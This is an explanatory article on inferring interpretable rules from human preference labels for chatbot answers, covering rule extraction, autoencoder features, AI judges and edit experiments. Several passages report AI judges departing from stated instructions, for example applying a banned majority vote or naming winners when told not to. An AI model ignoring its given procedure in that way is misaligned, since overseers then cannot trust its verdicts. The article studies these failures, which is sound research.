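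No single rule in the published selection has an agreement rate far from 50% across a whole dataset. In Chatbot Arena, the rule "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97.1% of pairs and favoured the chosen answer in 57.1% of those. A rule preferring numbered lists was more accurate, at 62.3%, but applied to only 45.5% of pairs. With random guesses for the remaining pairs, the length rule alone would match 56.9% of all choices and the list rule 55.6%. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, the list rule was 71.6% accurate but applied to 17.7% of pairs, so it would match only 53.8% of all choices.

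Some rules match people's preferences in one dataset and go against them in another. A rule favouring answers that put neutrality ahead of information was right 58.0% of the time in PRISM, where it applied to almost half the pairs. In Chatbot Arena it was right 40.8% of the time, so voters there tended to prefer the other answer.

Probably no voter wanted an answer to be "overly lengthy". A language model used that phrase to describe the winning answers, which a voter who wanted thoroughness would also have chosen. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may not reflect voters' reasons, and their software displays a warning about this each time it produces a list. They add, reasonably, that a harmful rule that fits the data well is worth knowing about even if no voter had it in mind, since a reward model trained on the same labels might learn it.

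### Features found without the labels

A search for rules that starts from the preference labels can fit chance patterns in them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this risk by first identifying how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, regardless of which was preferred, and then testing which differences predict the choices.

They convert each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one from the other. The difference contains a good deal of information about how the answers differ, but no single number in it means anything to a reader. To make it readable they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild its input from a handful of reusable parts:

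e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

The left side is the difference between the two embeddings. Each d is a fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers, the same for every pair in the dataset, and each z measures how strongly that pattern is present in this pair. The network can use only about four patterns per pair on average and must set the other z's to zero. Training adjusts the patterns until the rebuilt differences are as close as possible to the real ones. Because so few patterns are allowed per pair, each has to represent a difference that recurs often, such as one answer using emojis and the other not. A positive z means the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative z means the second does.

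To name each feature, GPT-5 describes how the answers differ in five pairs where that feature is strong. A smaller model then picks the answer that better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if these picks correlate significantly with z. On average, 20 of the 32 features in a dataset pass this test. A logistic regression then predicts the raters' choices from the features and the difference in length. This is policy capturing again, except that the cues come from the texts instead of from the experimenter.

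Because the features are fixed before any labels are used, the labels only have to determine a few dozen weights. Adding more features doesn't seem to help, since the predictions were no better with 128 features than with 32, and more of the features were redundant or hard to name.

### What the features show about raters

In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type add 19 percentage points to an answer's win rate. An answer that refuses the user's request has a win rate 31 points lower than one of equal length that doesn't. Many of the refusals were correct, and voters preferred the unsafe alternative. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a public test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its other scores barely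 changed. So the feature identifies the labels that teach a model to dislike refusals. Raters lean the other way in HH-RLHF, an older dataset collected by Anthropic, where going along with violent or illegal requests lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points.

A predictive rule can also mislead about why people prefer an answer. In Community Alignment, a dataset of answers that a model wrote to reflect diverse values, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Someone who asks for help planning a trip, for example, may not want a lecture on eco-friendly hotels. The raters may still care about the environment, since three quarters of them describe themselves as politically centre or left. The rule "prefer the answer that doesn't mention sustainability"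 has decent fidelity on this dataset, but it could fail badly on questions about the environment, where "prefer the answer that keeps to the question" would still work.

### Two thirds of a reward model's gain

Movva and colleagues measure how much the features capture by comparing their AUC with that of a reward model fine-tuned on the same dataset. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the results concern taste more than fact. The features' average AUC over five datasets is 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model and 0.5 for guessing.

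| Dataset | Reward model | Embedding difference | Features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The shares in the last column average 67%, which is the paper's headline figure. That is a large share for about four active features per pair. The ratio of the two average gains is slightly lower, at 65%.

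The features predict Reddit users' preferences slightly better than Arena voters' (0.717 against 0.700), but their share is much lower on Reddit because the reward model does much better there.

The middle column gives results for a regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference, before the autoencoder reduces them to 32 features. That regression averages 0.703, so about two thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model is already present in the embeddings, and one third comes from the reduction. The embeddings may not capture whether an answer is right, and the difference between them leaves out the question. On HH-RLHF, where the gap is widest, the researchers let the effect of an answer's embedding depend on the question, and AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674. A list of rules without conditions would also miss this dependence on the question, as with the earlier example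 of a rater who prefers long answers only for hard questions.

The AUC was computed from the numerical features, but someone who reads the report on a dataset sees only their names, and the table doesn't show the further loss this causes. A model's verdicts based on the names correlate with the features at only 0.33 on average. That average probably includes the features whose names failed the test, so the surviving names should fit somewhat better, but still loosely. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 of the most predictive features and found every name clear and 41 of them helpful, which suggests that the names are plausible. A person or an AI judge given only those names as rules would probably have an AUC below 0.672.

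Movva and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets and compared the top ten rules or features from each method for each dataset. Controlling for length, 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted the choices, against 28 of the 50 extracted rules. When joint regressions included both sets, the counts were 34 and 21. The extracted rules were more general, for example about answering directly and with specifics, and none of them captured the Arena voters' dislike of refusals or preference for formatting. On one safety dataset, however, eight extracted rules were significant in the joint regression, against four of the features. The overall result favours the newer method, but its own developers made the comparison, and the number of significant features doesn't measure how accurately they predict choices, because two strong rules can predict better than ten weak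 but significant ones.

### Dimensions from reasons a model makes up

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) find their dimensions without using any human choices. They draw pairs of options from a collection, with some pairs similar and others very different, and have a language model write reasons someone might choose each option. The model then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, with a description for each end. One dimension for films is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* as the example of the low end and *The Color Purple* as the example of the high end.

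The model then compares options on one dimension at a time, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns those comparisons into a score for each option. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the space of 4,096-number embeddings that best reproduces the scores. The researchers can then score any new option on every dimension from its embedding. To describe a person, they fit one weight per dimension to that person's choices.

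They report how much of the variation between options the dimensions account for. This is the share of the total variance in embedding differences between randomly drawn options that lies along the named directions. The last column below, derived from the paper's figures, gives the largest share that any set of the same number of directions could account for.

| Options | Dimensions | Variation accounted for | Highest possible |
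|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15% | 26% |
| Films | 10 | 15% | 31% |
| Wines | 15 | 17% | 32% |
| AI answers | 15 | 6% | 43% |

Ten random directions out of 4,096 would account for about 0.2%, so 15% is a substantial share. For AI answers, the best 15 directions would account for 43%, so the limit of 15 doesn't explain the low figure of 6%. The more likely reason is that two answers drawn at random usually respond to different questions, so most of the difference between them is subject matter. Subject matter is part of people's taste in films, and dimensions such as science-fiction worldbuilding capture it. The dimensions for AI answers include conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, which leave out the subject and overlap with one another. A rater normally compares two answers to the same question, so the 6% probably understates how well these dimensions describe the differences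 a rater sees.

Wojtowicz and colleagues call this quantity "choice variance", which is misleading because it doesn't depend on anyone's choices. Suppose that 94% of the variation between answers is in their subject and 6% is in their tone, and that a rater always chooses by tone. A dimension for tone would account for only 6% of the variation but predict every choice, while a dimension for subject would account for 94% and predict none. The 15% for moral dilemmas therefore doesn't mean that ten rules explain 15% of people's moral choices, and the 6% isn't evidence that rules for AI answers must fail.

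Two preregistered experiments collected choices, one from 450 people about moral dilemmas and the other from 449 people about films. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each choice from the other 19. About a third of the participants only made choices. For this group, weights on the ten named dimensions predicted choices better than weights on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

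Random directions are a weak baseline because they contain very little of what distinguishes the options. All participants also shared the same random set, so the size of the gain over this baseline depends partly on which set was drawn. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which options vary most, is a stronger baseline. The named dimensions did better than it on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Naming the dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, which is a more useful finding than the gain over random directions for anyone who needs to read the result.

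The other participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw three statements about what the choice seemed to imply, such as that they liked emotional films. Some could accept or remove each statement, and others could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The next table compares predictions made from the same dimensions with and without this feedback.

| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
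|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Removing statements about films didn't improve the predictions (the drop of 0.7 is well within chance). But the same participants clearly preferred the summary of their taste that used their feedback, and rated its predictions as more accurate. The two results don't describe exactly the same model, because the summaries came from settings that Wojtowicz and colleagues later found gave too much weight to the feedback, while the accuracy figures use settings tuned afterwards by cross-validation. Still, a rater's approval of a rule set clearly can't replace testing it on held-out choices.

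There was no such experiment with AI answers. The accuracy gains are also weak evidence of how complete the rules are, because they measure improvement over a poor baseline rather than the remaining gap to the highest achievable accuracy.

### How much of the shortfall may be noise

These results are easier to compare as accuracy. If the order of the answers is random and a predictor's scores are roughly normal, an AUC of 0.672 corresponds to matching about 62% of the choices, and 0.766 to about 70%. On Community Alignment, this conversion gives 70% for the reward model, whose actual accuracy was 68.6%. By this measure, rules extracted in very different ways perform similarly. Five rules reached 61% in the larger reversed test. In experiments by Clifford and colleagues, majority votes of 30 rules matched 61% of held-out choices, and an AI judge given the same rules matched 65%.

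The features that Movva and colleagues found therefore fail to predict about 38 choices in a hundred. A reward model predicts eight of these from the texts on held-out pairs, so those eight reflect preferences that the features don't capture, rather than noise. This gap is largest on HH-RLHF. The other 30 may reflect inconsistency, or stable preferences that the reward model missed too. A reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of 3 billion did hardly any better on Community Alignment (68.7%), which is mild evidence that there isn't much left to find, at least for models of this type trained on this amount of data.

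How complete the features are depends on how many of those 30 are noise. If the reward model had reached the noise ceiling, the features would capture 12 of the 20 possible points above guessing, or 60%. They would capture 40% with a ceiling of 80%, the upper limit from the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and 30% with a ceiling of 90%.

Both the features and the reward model had their highest AUC on the Reddit dataset, where the researchers kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one. This filter removes many near-ties, which should make the labels cleaner and raise AUC. It may not be the whole reason for the result, because Reddit differs from the other datasets in other ways too.

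Some of the apparent noise is stable disagreement between raters. Most raters in Community Alignment prefer lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Using 16 conversations per rater to fit each rater's own weight for this feature raised AUC by up to 1.1%, a small but reliable gain. In AlpacaEval, some of the noise comes from ties. When the four people who judged a pair split two against two, Findeis and colleagues chose the preferred response at random, so no rule can predict those labels.

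## The same rules applied by different models and procedures

In experiments by Clifford and colleagues, an AI judge applying a set of rules matched about four percentage points more of the held-out choices than a majority vote of the same rules. The gap must come from how each procedure turned the rules into verdicts.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A gives two correct sentences about blotting and cold water. Answer B has six numbered steps and far more detail, but one step recommends hot water, which sets the stain. An analyst has three rules:

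1. Prefer the answer without factual errors.
2. Prefer the more detailed answer.
3. Prefer the answer with numbered steps.

The first rule favours A and the other two favour B, so a majority vote picks B. A fixed priority order, in which the first applicable rule decides, picks A. An AI judge might also pick A, reasoning that hot water defeats the purpose. Now suppose B's only error is the year of the carpet cleaner's patent. The vote still picks B and the priority order still picks A, but the AI judge may decide that the year hardly matters and switch to B. Across the two pairs, the three procedures give three different sets of verdicts, and the list of rules doesn't determine which is right.

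Majority votes also depend on how often similar rules are repeated in the list. If the analyst adds "avoid false claims" and "prefer advice that works", A wins the original pair by three votes to two, although the two rules add hardly any new content.

### Discoverer, rule reader and executor

In Clifford and colleagues' method, a discoverer proposes the rules, a rule reader applies them one by one, and an executor produces the verdict. When an AI judge is the executor, it works directly from the list of rules and does not use the rule reader's votes.

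They tested this on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. In each of the 18 runs, the same model proposed the rules, read them and served as the AI judge. The table gives average results on held-out pairs for the original rules and for a refined set described below.

| Executor | Accuracy, original rules | Accuracy, refined rules | Agreement with AI judge, original | Agreement with AI judge, refined |
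|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable rule decides | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original rules, the AI judge was more accurate than the majority vote in 17 of the 18 runs and tied in the other, but the two disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Since exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, the accuracy figures imply that only the judge was right on 15.2% of all pairs and only the vote on 11.4%. Replacing the vote with the judge therefore changes more than a quarter of the verdicts and raises accuracy by about four points.

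Some of the AI judge's lead probably comes from pairs that few or no rules cover. The original rules each covered about 17% of held-out pairs on average, so a typical pair received about five of a possible 30 votes, and some will have received none. The majority vote settles every tie by picking the first answer, which is no better than tossing a coin, whereas an AI judge can use its own view of which answer is better. Adding rules did not reliably help. On Chatbot Arena, the majority vote got worse beyond 20 to 30 rules because weak rules began to outvote good ones.

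### How models read the same rule

Before the executor can count votes, a model has to decide which answer each rule favours, and models disagree about that too. Clifford and colleagues had all six models read ten of the original rules from each discoverer. When two models both thought that a rule applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for two runs of the same model. Agreement on whether a rule applied at all was higher, at 82.8% between different models and 87.0% between runs of the same model.

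Some of the disagreement between models therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency. If the votes split evenly between the two answers, the correction that psychologists use for inconsistent judges gives a correlation of about 0.73 between the consistent part of the models' judgements, where 1 would mean that they interpret the rules the same way. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement. It agreed with the others only 65 to 67% of the time, while DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78 to 80% of the time, almost as often as one model agrees with itself. Stronger models may well interpret these rules more similarly.

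Broad moral rules seem harder to apply consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. Five models would disagree in half of all cases even if each independently departed from a common reading only 13% of the time. The models disagreed much more often on two of the rules. One of these requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the models split over it in more than 85% of cases, compared with the 94% expected if each had tossed a coin.

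The rule "Minimise harm" shows how such splits can arise, because it can be read as covering only physical harm or as including hurt feelings and damaged reputations. He and colleagues found that the models leaned towards broad readings by default, but not for every rule. When they told every model to use the same approach to interpreting the five most disputed rules, such as reading the words narrowly or considering the rule's purpose, disagreement usually fell. An instruction about how to read the rules can therefore change verdicts as much as a new rule would, so an analyst who publishes the list should also publish that instruction.

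People also disagree where a written standard has a gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three AI judges graded Thai bar-exam essays. The regulations gave 0 or 1 for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they didn't cover a correct answer that omits a decisive citation. On one such essay, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, and the AI judges gave 5.5 or 6. All six graders had seen the omission but disagreed about how to classify it. In other cases, human raters share a convention that nobody has written down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that AI judges read criteria literally, while people who grade learners' essays compare them with other learners' essays. Its data can't separate this from other explanations, such as a tendency among AI judges to avoid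 top marks.

Different models can apply the same written rules more or less strictly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Design choices rarely affected how often the judges were right, but switching models changed their leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. The numbering of a scale can also affect verdicts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to the levels of a scale but kept the descriptions, then converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of judge and test set, the verdicts changed at least as much as they did when the judge repeated the task. Using several judges is only a partial safeguard, because related models judge similarly. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), judges from different model families disagreed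 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

### Refining the rules

Clifford and colleagues tried to write better rules with a procedure they call ICAI+, after Inverse Constitutional AI. It tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled training pairs. It drops a rule that covers fewer than 2 to 4% of the pairs, or that is right less than 55 to 60% of the time on the pairs it covers. If a rule does only slightly better than that, a language model rewrites it using examples that the rule got right and wrong, and the procedure tests the new version in the same way. This continues until 50 rules have passed, and the usual search selects 30 of them. Rewriting improved on filtering alone, since majority votes of ten rewritten rules did better than votes of ten rules that had only been filtered.

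Average coverage rose from about 17% to 50%, so a typical pair received about 15 votes. The majority vote was almost as accurate as the AI judge, which did better in 11 runs and worse in seven. The two still disagreed on 21.6% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. On these figures, an auditor can choose the vote, which anyone can recount, with almost no loss of accuracy.

However, the vote may be less transparent than it looks. The original rules were often concrete, such as preferring bullet points, but one refined rule favours the answer that "conveys information accurately and completely, avoiding both unnecessary wordiness and insufficient detail", which is close to "choose the better answer". The votes are easy to count, but each vote on this rule depends on a language model's judgement of what is unnecessary or insufficient. Refinement may therefore have moved the hidden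 judgement from the executor to the rule reader. The same model held both roles, so its preferences would then influence both the vote and the judge, making them agree more often.

Agreement across models supports this suspicion. Clearer rules should have made the models agree more, but their agreement on which answer a rule favours rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, well within the margin of error. Agreement on whether a rule applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Clifford and colleagues attribute most of that fall to GPT-5.4-nano and suggest that the refined rules are less ambiguous but more complex.

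### Which rule sets look short

The length of a rule set also depends on the procedure that applies it. In a written list, "Go with the majority of these 11 rules" takes one extra line. A decision tree checks one rule at a time, and each branch ends in a leaf that gives the verdict. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce an exact majority of d rules, where d is odd, so a tree for 11 rules needs at least 32.

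If all 11 rules apply, a branch can end in verdict A only after six rules have favoured A, because otherwise the remaining rules could still reverse the result. At most five rules then remain unchecked, so each leaf with verdict A covers at most 2⁵ = 32 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes. A wins in 1,024 combinations, so verdict A alone needs at least 1,024/32 = 32 leaves.

The real number of leaves is far higher, at least 924. There are 462 ways for a bare majority of the rules, six of the 11, to favour A. Each needs its own leaf, because the branch leading to it must have checked all six rules that favour A. The same is true for B, which doubles the total. A priority order over 11 rules needs only 23 leaves, two for each rule and one for when none applies.

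Limiting a decision tree to a readable size tends to produce something like a priority order, even if the rater weighs everything together. With the refined rules, the single decision tree agreed with the priority order on 95.5% of pairs and with the majority vote on 83.7%. A short tree that predicts a court's decisions is therefore weak evidence that the judges run through a few checks in sequence.

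This limit on trees may explain why the single tree did worse than the majority vote. But the combined trees, which can approximate a count, did no better than the vote. Clifford and colleagues infer that the AI judge's remaining lead comes from a complex policy of its own.

### Separating the rules from the judge

When an AI judge applies vague rules, some of its accuracy comes from the judge rather than the rules. For PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat produced rules about understanding the user's concern, relationships and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini produced rules about practical cash-flow advice, cleaning steps and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. Each model then judged held-out pairs with its own list, and they matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the choices, respectively. Clifford and colleagues conclude that quite different explanations can predict the same data equally well. Another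 possibility is that both judges would have scored about 66% with almost any list. Majority votes of the rules in each list scored 65.2% and 60.8%, although with 400 test pairs that difference could be due to chance.

Testing whether the rules help a judge requires running the same judge on the same pairs without them, which Clifford and colleagues don't report doing. The original Inverse Constitutional AI study did, and GPT-4o matched more AlpacaEval choices without rules (73%) than with them. In the later experiments, GPT-4o matched 64.1% of AlpacaEval choices with the original rules and 68.0% with the refined ones. The pairs and prompts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but these rules may have added nothing.

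A second control gives the judge irrelevant rules, because any list of instructions may make it less accurate. The irrelevant list should resemble the real one in length and style, and could come from another dataset or from running the rule search on shuffled labels. Suppose a judge scores 62% without rules, 59% with irrelevant rules and 65% with the extracted ones, where guessing would score 50%. The judge scores nine points above guessing even with irrelevant rules, and the content of the extracted rules adds another six. The gain over the judge without rules is only three points.

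The control can't show that a rule is wrong. If the rater and the judge both prefer accurate answers, the rule "prefer the accurate answer" may describe the rater perfectly without changing any of the judge's verdicts. The judge's score is then no evidence for the rule.

Many evaluations openly let the judge decide how to apply the rules. The prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) states that not every criterion will apply and that the judge should use its own judgement to weigh those that matter. Every rule set in that comparison is used with the same prompt, so the rules can fairly be credited with the difference between two rule sets' scores, but not with the scores themselves. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) runs the reverse control by giving a predictor the text of the criteria without the answers. It finds signs that this text alone helps to predict the judge's verdicts, which would be another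 source of accuracy unrelated to the judge's assessment of the answers.

### Do a judge's scores explain its verdict?

In another test, the judge scores each criterion and gives an overall verdict, and researchers check whether the scores account for the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena. The judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. A regression predicted each judge's verdict from its five scores. This is policy capturing again, except that the judge supplies the cues. A second regression added squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria affect one another.

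| Judge | Variation explained by a weighted sum | Still unexplained after adding squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 87–91% |

GPT-4o-mini's 70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, similar to the average of 0.80 in earlier studies of human judges. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the correlation is only about 0.3.

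Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow the criteria they were given, but the low figures have other possible causes. The prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject. A judge that did so would put more weight on correctness in mathematics and on style in poetry, and a regression with one set of weights would leave that variation unexplained. The procedure also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a judge's answer. The judges were small or old models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

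The criteria scores can also explain a judge's verdicts well when the judge didn't use the criteria. The scores for most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93. A judge that formed one overall impression and then filled in all five scores to match would produce similarly high correlations, and the regression would explain its verdicts very well. Published rankings also hide the problem, because the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation once the verdicts had been turned into a ranking of whole models.

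A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the unexplained part of a judge's scores as a bias to contain. Its method shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that a bias of the measured size is unlikely to change them much. The method doesn't identify what else influenced the judge's scores.

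### Verdicts where the criteria conflict

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, removed most of these ambiguities by telling the judges which of two answers did better on each of five criteria. A judge could pick a winner only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, the judge had to call the case undetermined, and the prompt explicitly banned majority voting.

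Six open models, running without reasoning, judged every case without a conflict correctly but wrongly picked a winner in 9 to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers to remove verdicts that depended on position. In the 577 instances where a model chose the same answer both times, that answer was always the one that won on more criteria. These models seem to use the banned majority vote, at least where their choice is stable. With reasoning enabled, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements.

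A capable model can therefore follow an executor that the prompt states. If the prompt leaves it out, the model may supply its own. When GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers and had no instructions about trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. In 119 of these, it didn't state why one criterion should outweigh another. When the prompt stated the rule, the model didn't pick a winner in any of the 400.

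Conflicts may be less common in ordinary use than in a test built around them. Pan and colleagues examined 30,425 comparisons in which people had scored two answers on four criteria and chosen an overall winner. In 78% of them, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so most reasonable models or procedures applying the criteria would choose it. The rater's overall choice differed from that answer in only 0.9% of the cases where the two could be compared. Allowing limited trade-offs, with each criterion given between 20% and 40% of the weight, settled another 2.5% of cases, but the result disagreed with the rater more often, at 3.9%.

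Naming the model or procedure that applies a rule doesn't determine how it will interpret the criteria. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs from another collection on which four people agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol was explicitly told not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted, and it saw each pair in both orders. It still picked a winner in 16 of 45 usable replies. Each time, it had scored the criteria as not conflicting and then applied the rule correctly to those scores.

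People also differ in how they read the criteria. The researchers applied the rule by computer to 2,707 judgements in which the rater had a clear overall favourite. The rule contradicted that favourite 0.6% of the time when it used the rater's own scores on the three criteria, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of the other three raters. Using a single other rater's scores gave a similar gap on a slightly smaller sample. The 0.6% is probably too low, because someone who scores the criteria and names a favourite in one sitting may make the two match. The 28.8% still shows that a rule like "prefer the more helpful answer" can give the wrong verdict for a particular rater when someone else decides which answer is more helpful.

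## Experiments that change what the rater sees

Changing the model or procedure that applies a rule set shows how much the rules leave open, but not which of two rules a rater follows when both fit the same labels. Leo Breiman described this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five predictors out of 30 for a regression. Many of them may fit almost equally well, and each suggests a different account of what matters. The same problem appeared in PRISM, where two very different lists of rules each matched about 66% of the choices.

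The hundred pairs show the same problem on a small scale. Rule A, "prefer the longer answer", leads Rule B, "prefer the answer with more facts", by 80 matches to 74, and all of that lead comes from the ten pairs in which they disagree. In those ten, the rater should pick the longer answer about eight times. A rater who gave length and facts equal weight would choose at random in these pairs, and would pick the longer answer eight or more times with probability (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Nine longer picks would meet the threshold, but a rater who averages eight makes nine or more only 38% of the time.

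More labels of the same kind would help slowly, because nine in ten new pairs would again be useless for this question. An experimenter can instead write pairs in which the longer answer always has fewer facts. With 30 of these, the rater should pick the longer answer about 24 times, and the result would pass the threshold 97% of the time. Two more sets would complete the test. The rater will still pick the longer answer 80% of the time when both answers state the same facts, and will split evenly between answers of the same length that differ in facts. Rule A, rather than Rule B, is therefore the right description of this rater.

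The experiment separates only the features that the experimenter thought to separate. If the longer answers in the new pairs also have more headings, the rater may be choosing by headings rather than by length.

### Random features for human raters

In studies of people, researchers often vary many features at once. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two profiles, such as two job applicants, and the experimenter draws each attribute of each profile at random. The random draws break links found in real cases, such as the link between length and facts. Researchers can then estimate an attribute's effect, averaged over everything else in the profiles, by comparing how often profiles win with it and without it. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call this effect the average marginal component effect.

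A writer could produce long and short versions of chatbot answers, each with many or few facts, and the experimenter could pair them at random. The rater of the hundred pairs would choose a long answer 80% of the time against a short one and 50% of the time against another long one, or 65% on average. Short answers would win 35% of the time, so the effect of length would be 30 points. The effect of facts would be zero.

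An average effect can go against what most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters choose paragraphs over lists 55% of the time, and the other 40% choose lists 90% of the time. Lists then win 63% of the comparisons, although most raters lean towards paragraphs.

Choices between invented profiles may also differ from real decisions. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested this in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior*, using Swiss towns where residents had voted on individual applications for citizenship. They report that the effects estimated from paired profiles were on average within two percentage points of those in the real votes. This is good evidence that the method works for short profiles with a few listed attributes, but weaker evidence that it works for answers of several hundred words, where it is hard to change one feature without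 changing others.

### Edits that change too much

Lengthening an answer without adding facts also makes it repetitive. A rater who rejects the longer answer may still like length but dislike the repetition more. Language models now do most of the editing in such experiments, and they also make changes nobody requested, such as correcting spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with these side effects by editing twice. To measure how a trait affects a reward model's score, a language model removes the trait from an answer that has it and then puts it back:

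effect = score(trait removed, then restored) − score(trait removed)

If an answer lacks the trait, the model adds it and then removes it. Either way, the model has rewritten both texts in the comparison, so any correction it always makes appears in both and cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a trait that should have no effect on a reward model's score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors, which should lower the score, only to the reviews that did. One review with errors scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these scores would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then restored the vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews,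 the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

For the cancellation to work, the editor's side effects must not depend on whether it adds or removes the trait, and their influence on the score must simply add to the trait's. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these conditions, but they don't claim that every edit meets them.

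For several leading reward models, the measured effect of length was much smaller with this method than with a plain comparison of long and short answers. The paper suggests that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. A model built to correct another's biases reduced the effect of length by less than the plain comparison implied, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

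Length is difficult to isolate with this method, though. GPT-4o was instructed to make an answer longer and change nothing else, but the extra words inevitably add content. In one of the published samples, it lengthened a note that solid-state drives come in smaller sizes by adding an explanation. Lengthening a text adds such content and shortening one removes it, so these changes depend on the direction of the edit and don't cancel. The estimate therefore combines the effects of length and added information, which an experiment would have to separate for Rules A and B.

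*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to edit answers into vague and precise versions of about the same length. One prompt asks for a vaguer answer that touches on many aspects of the question without detail, and a second asks for a more precise one. The vague version therefore covers more topics, while the precise version goes deeper into one, so a rater who prefers the vague version may like its breadth rather than its vagueness.

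### Testing reasons on reward models

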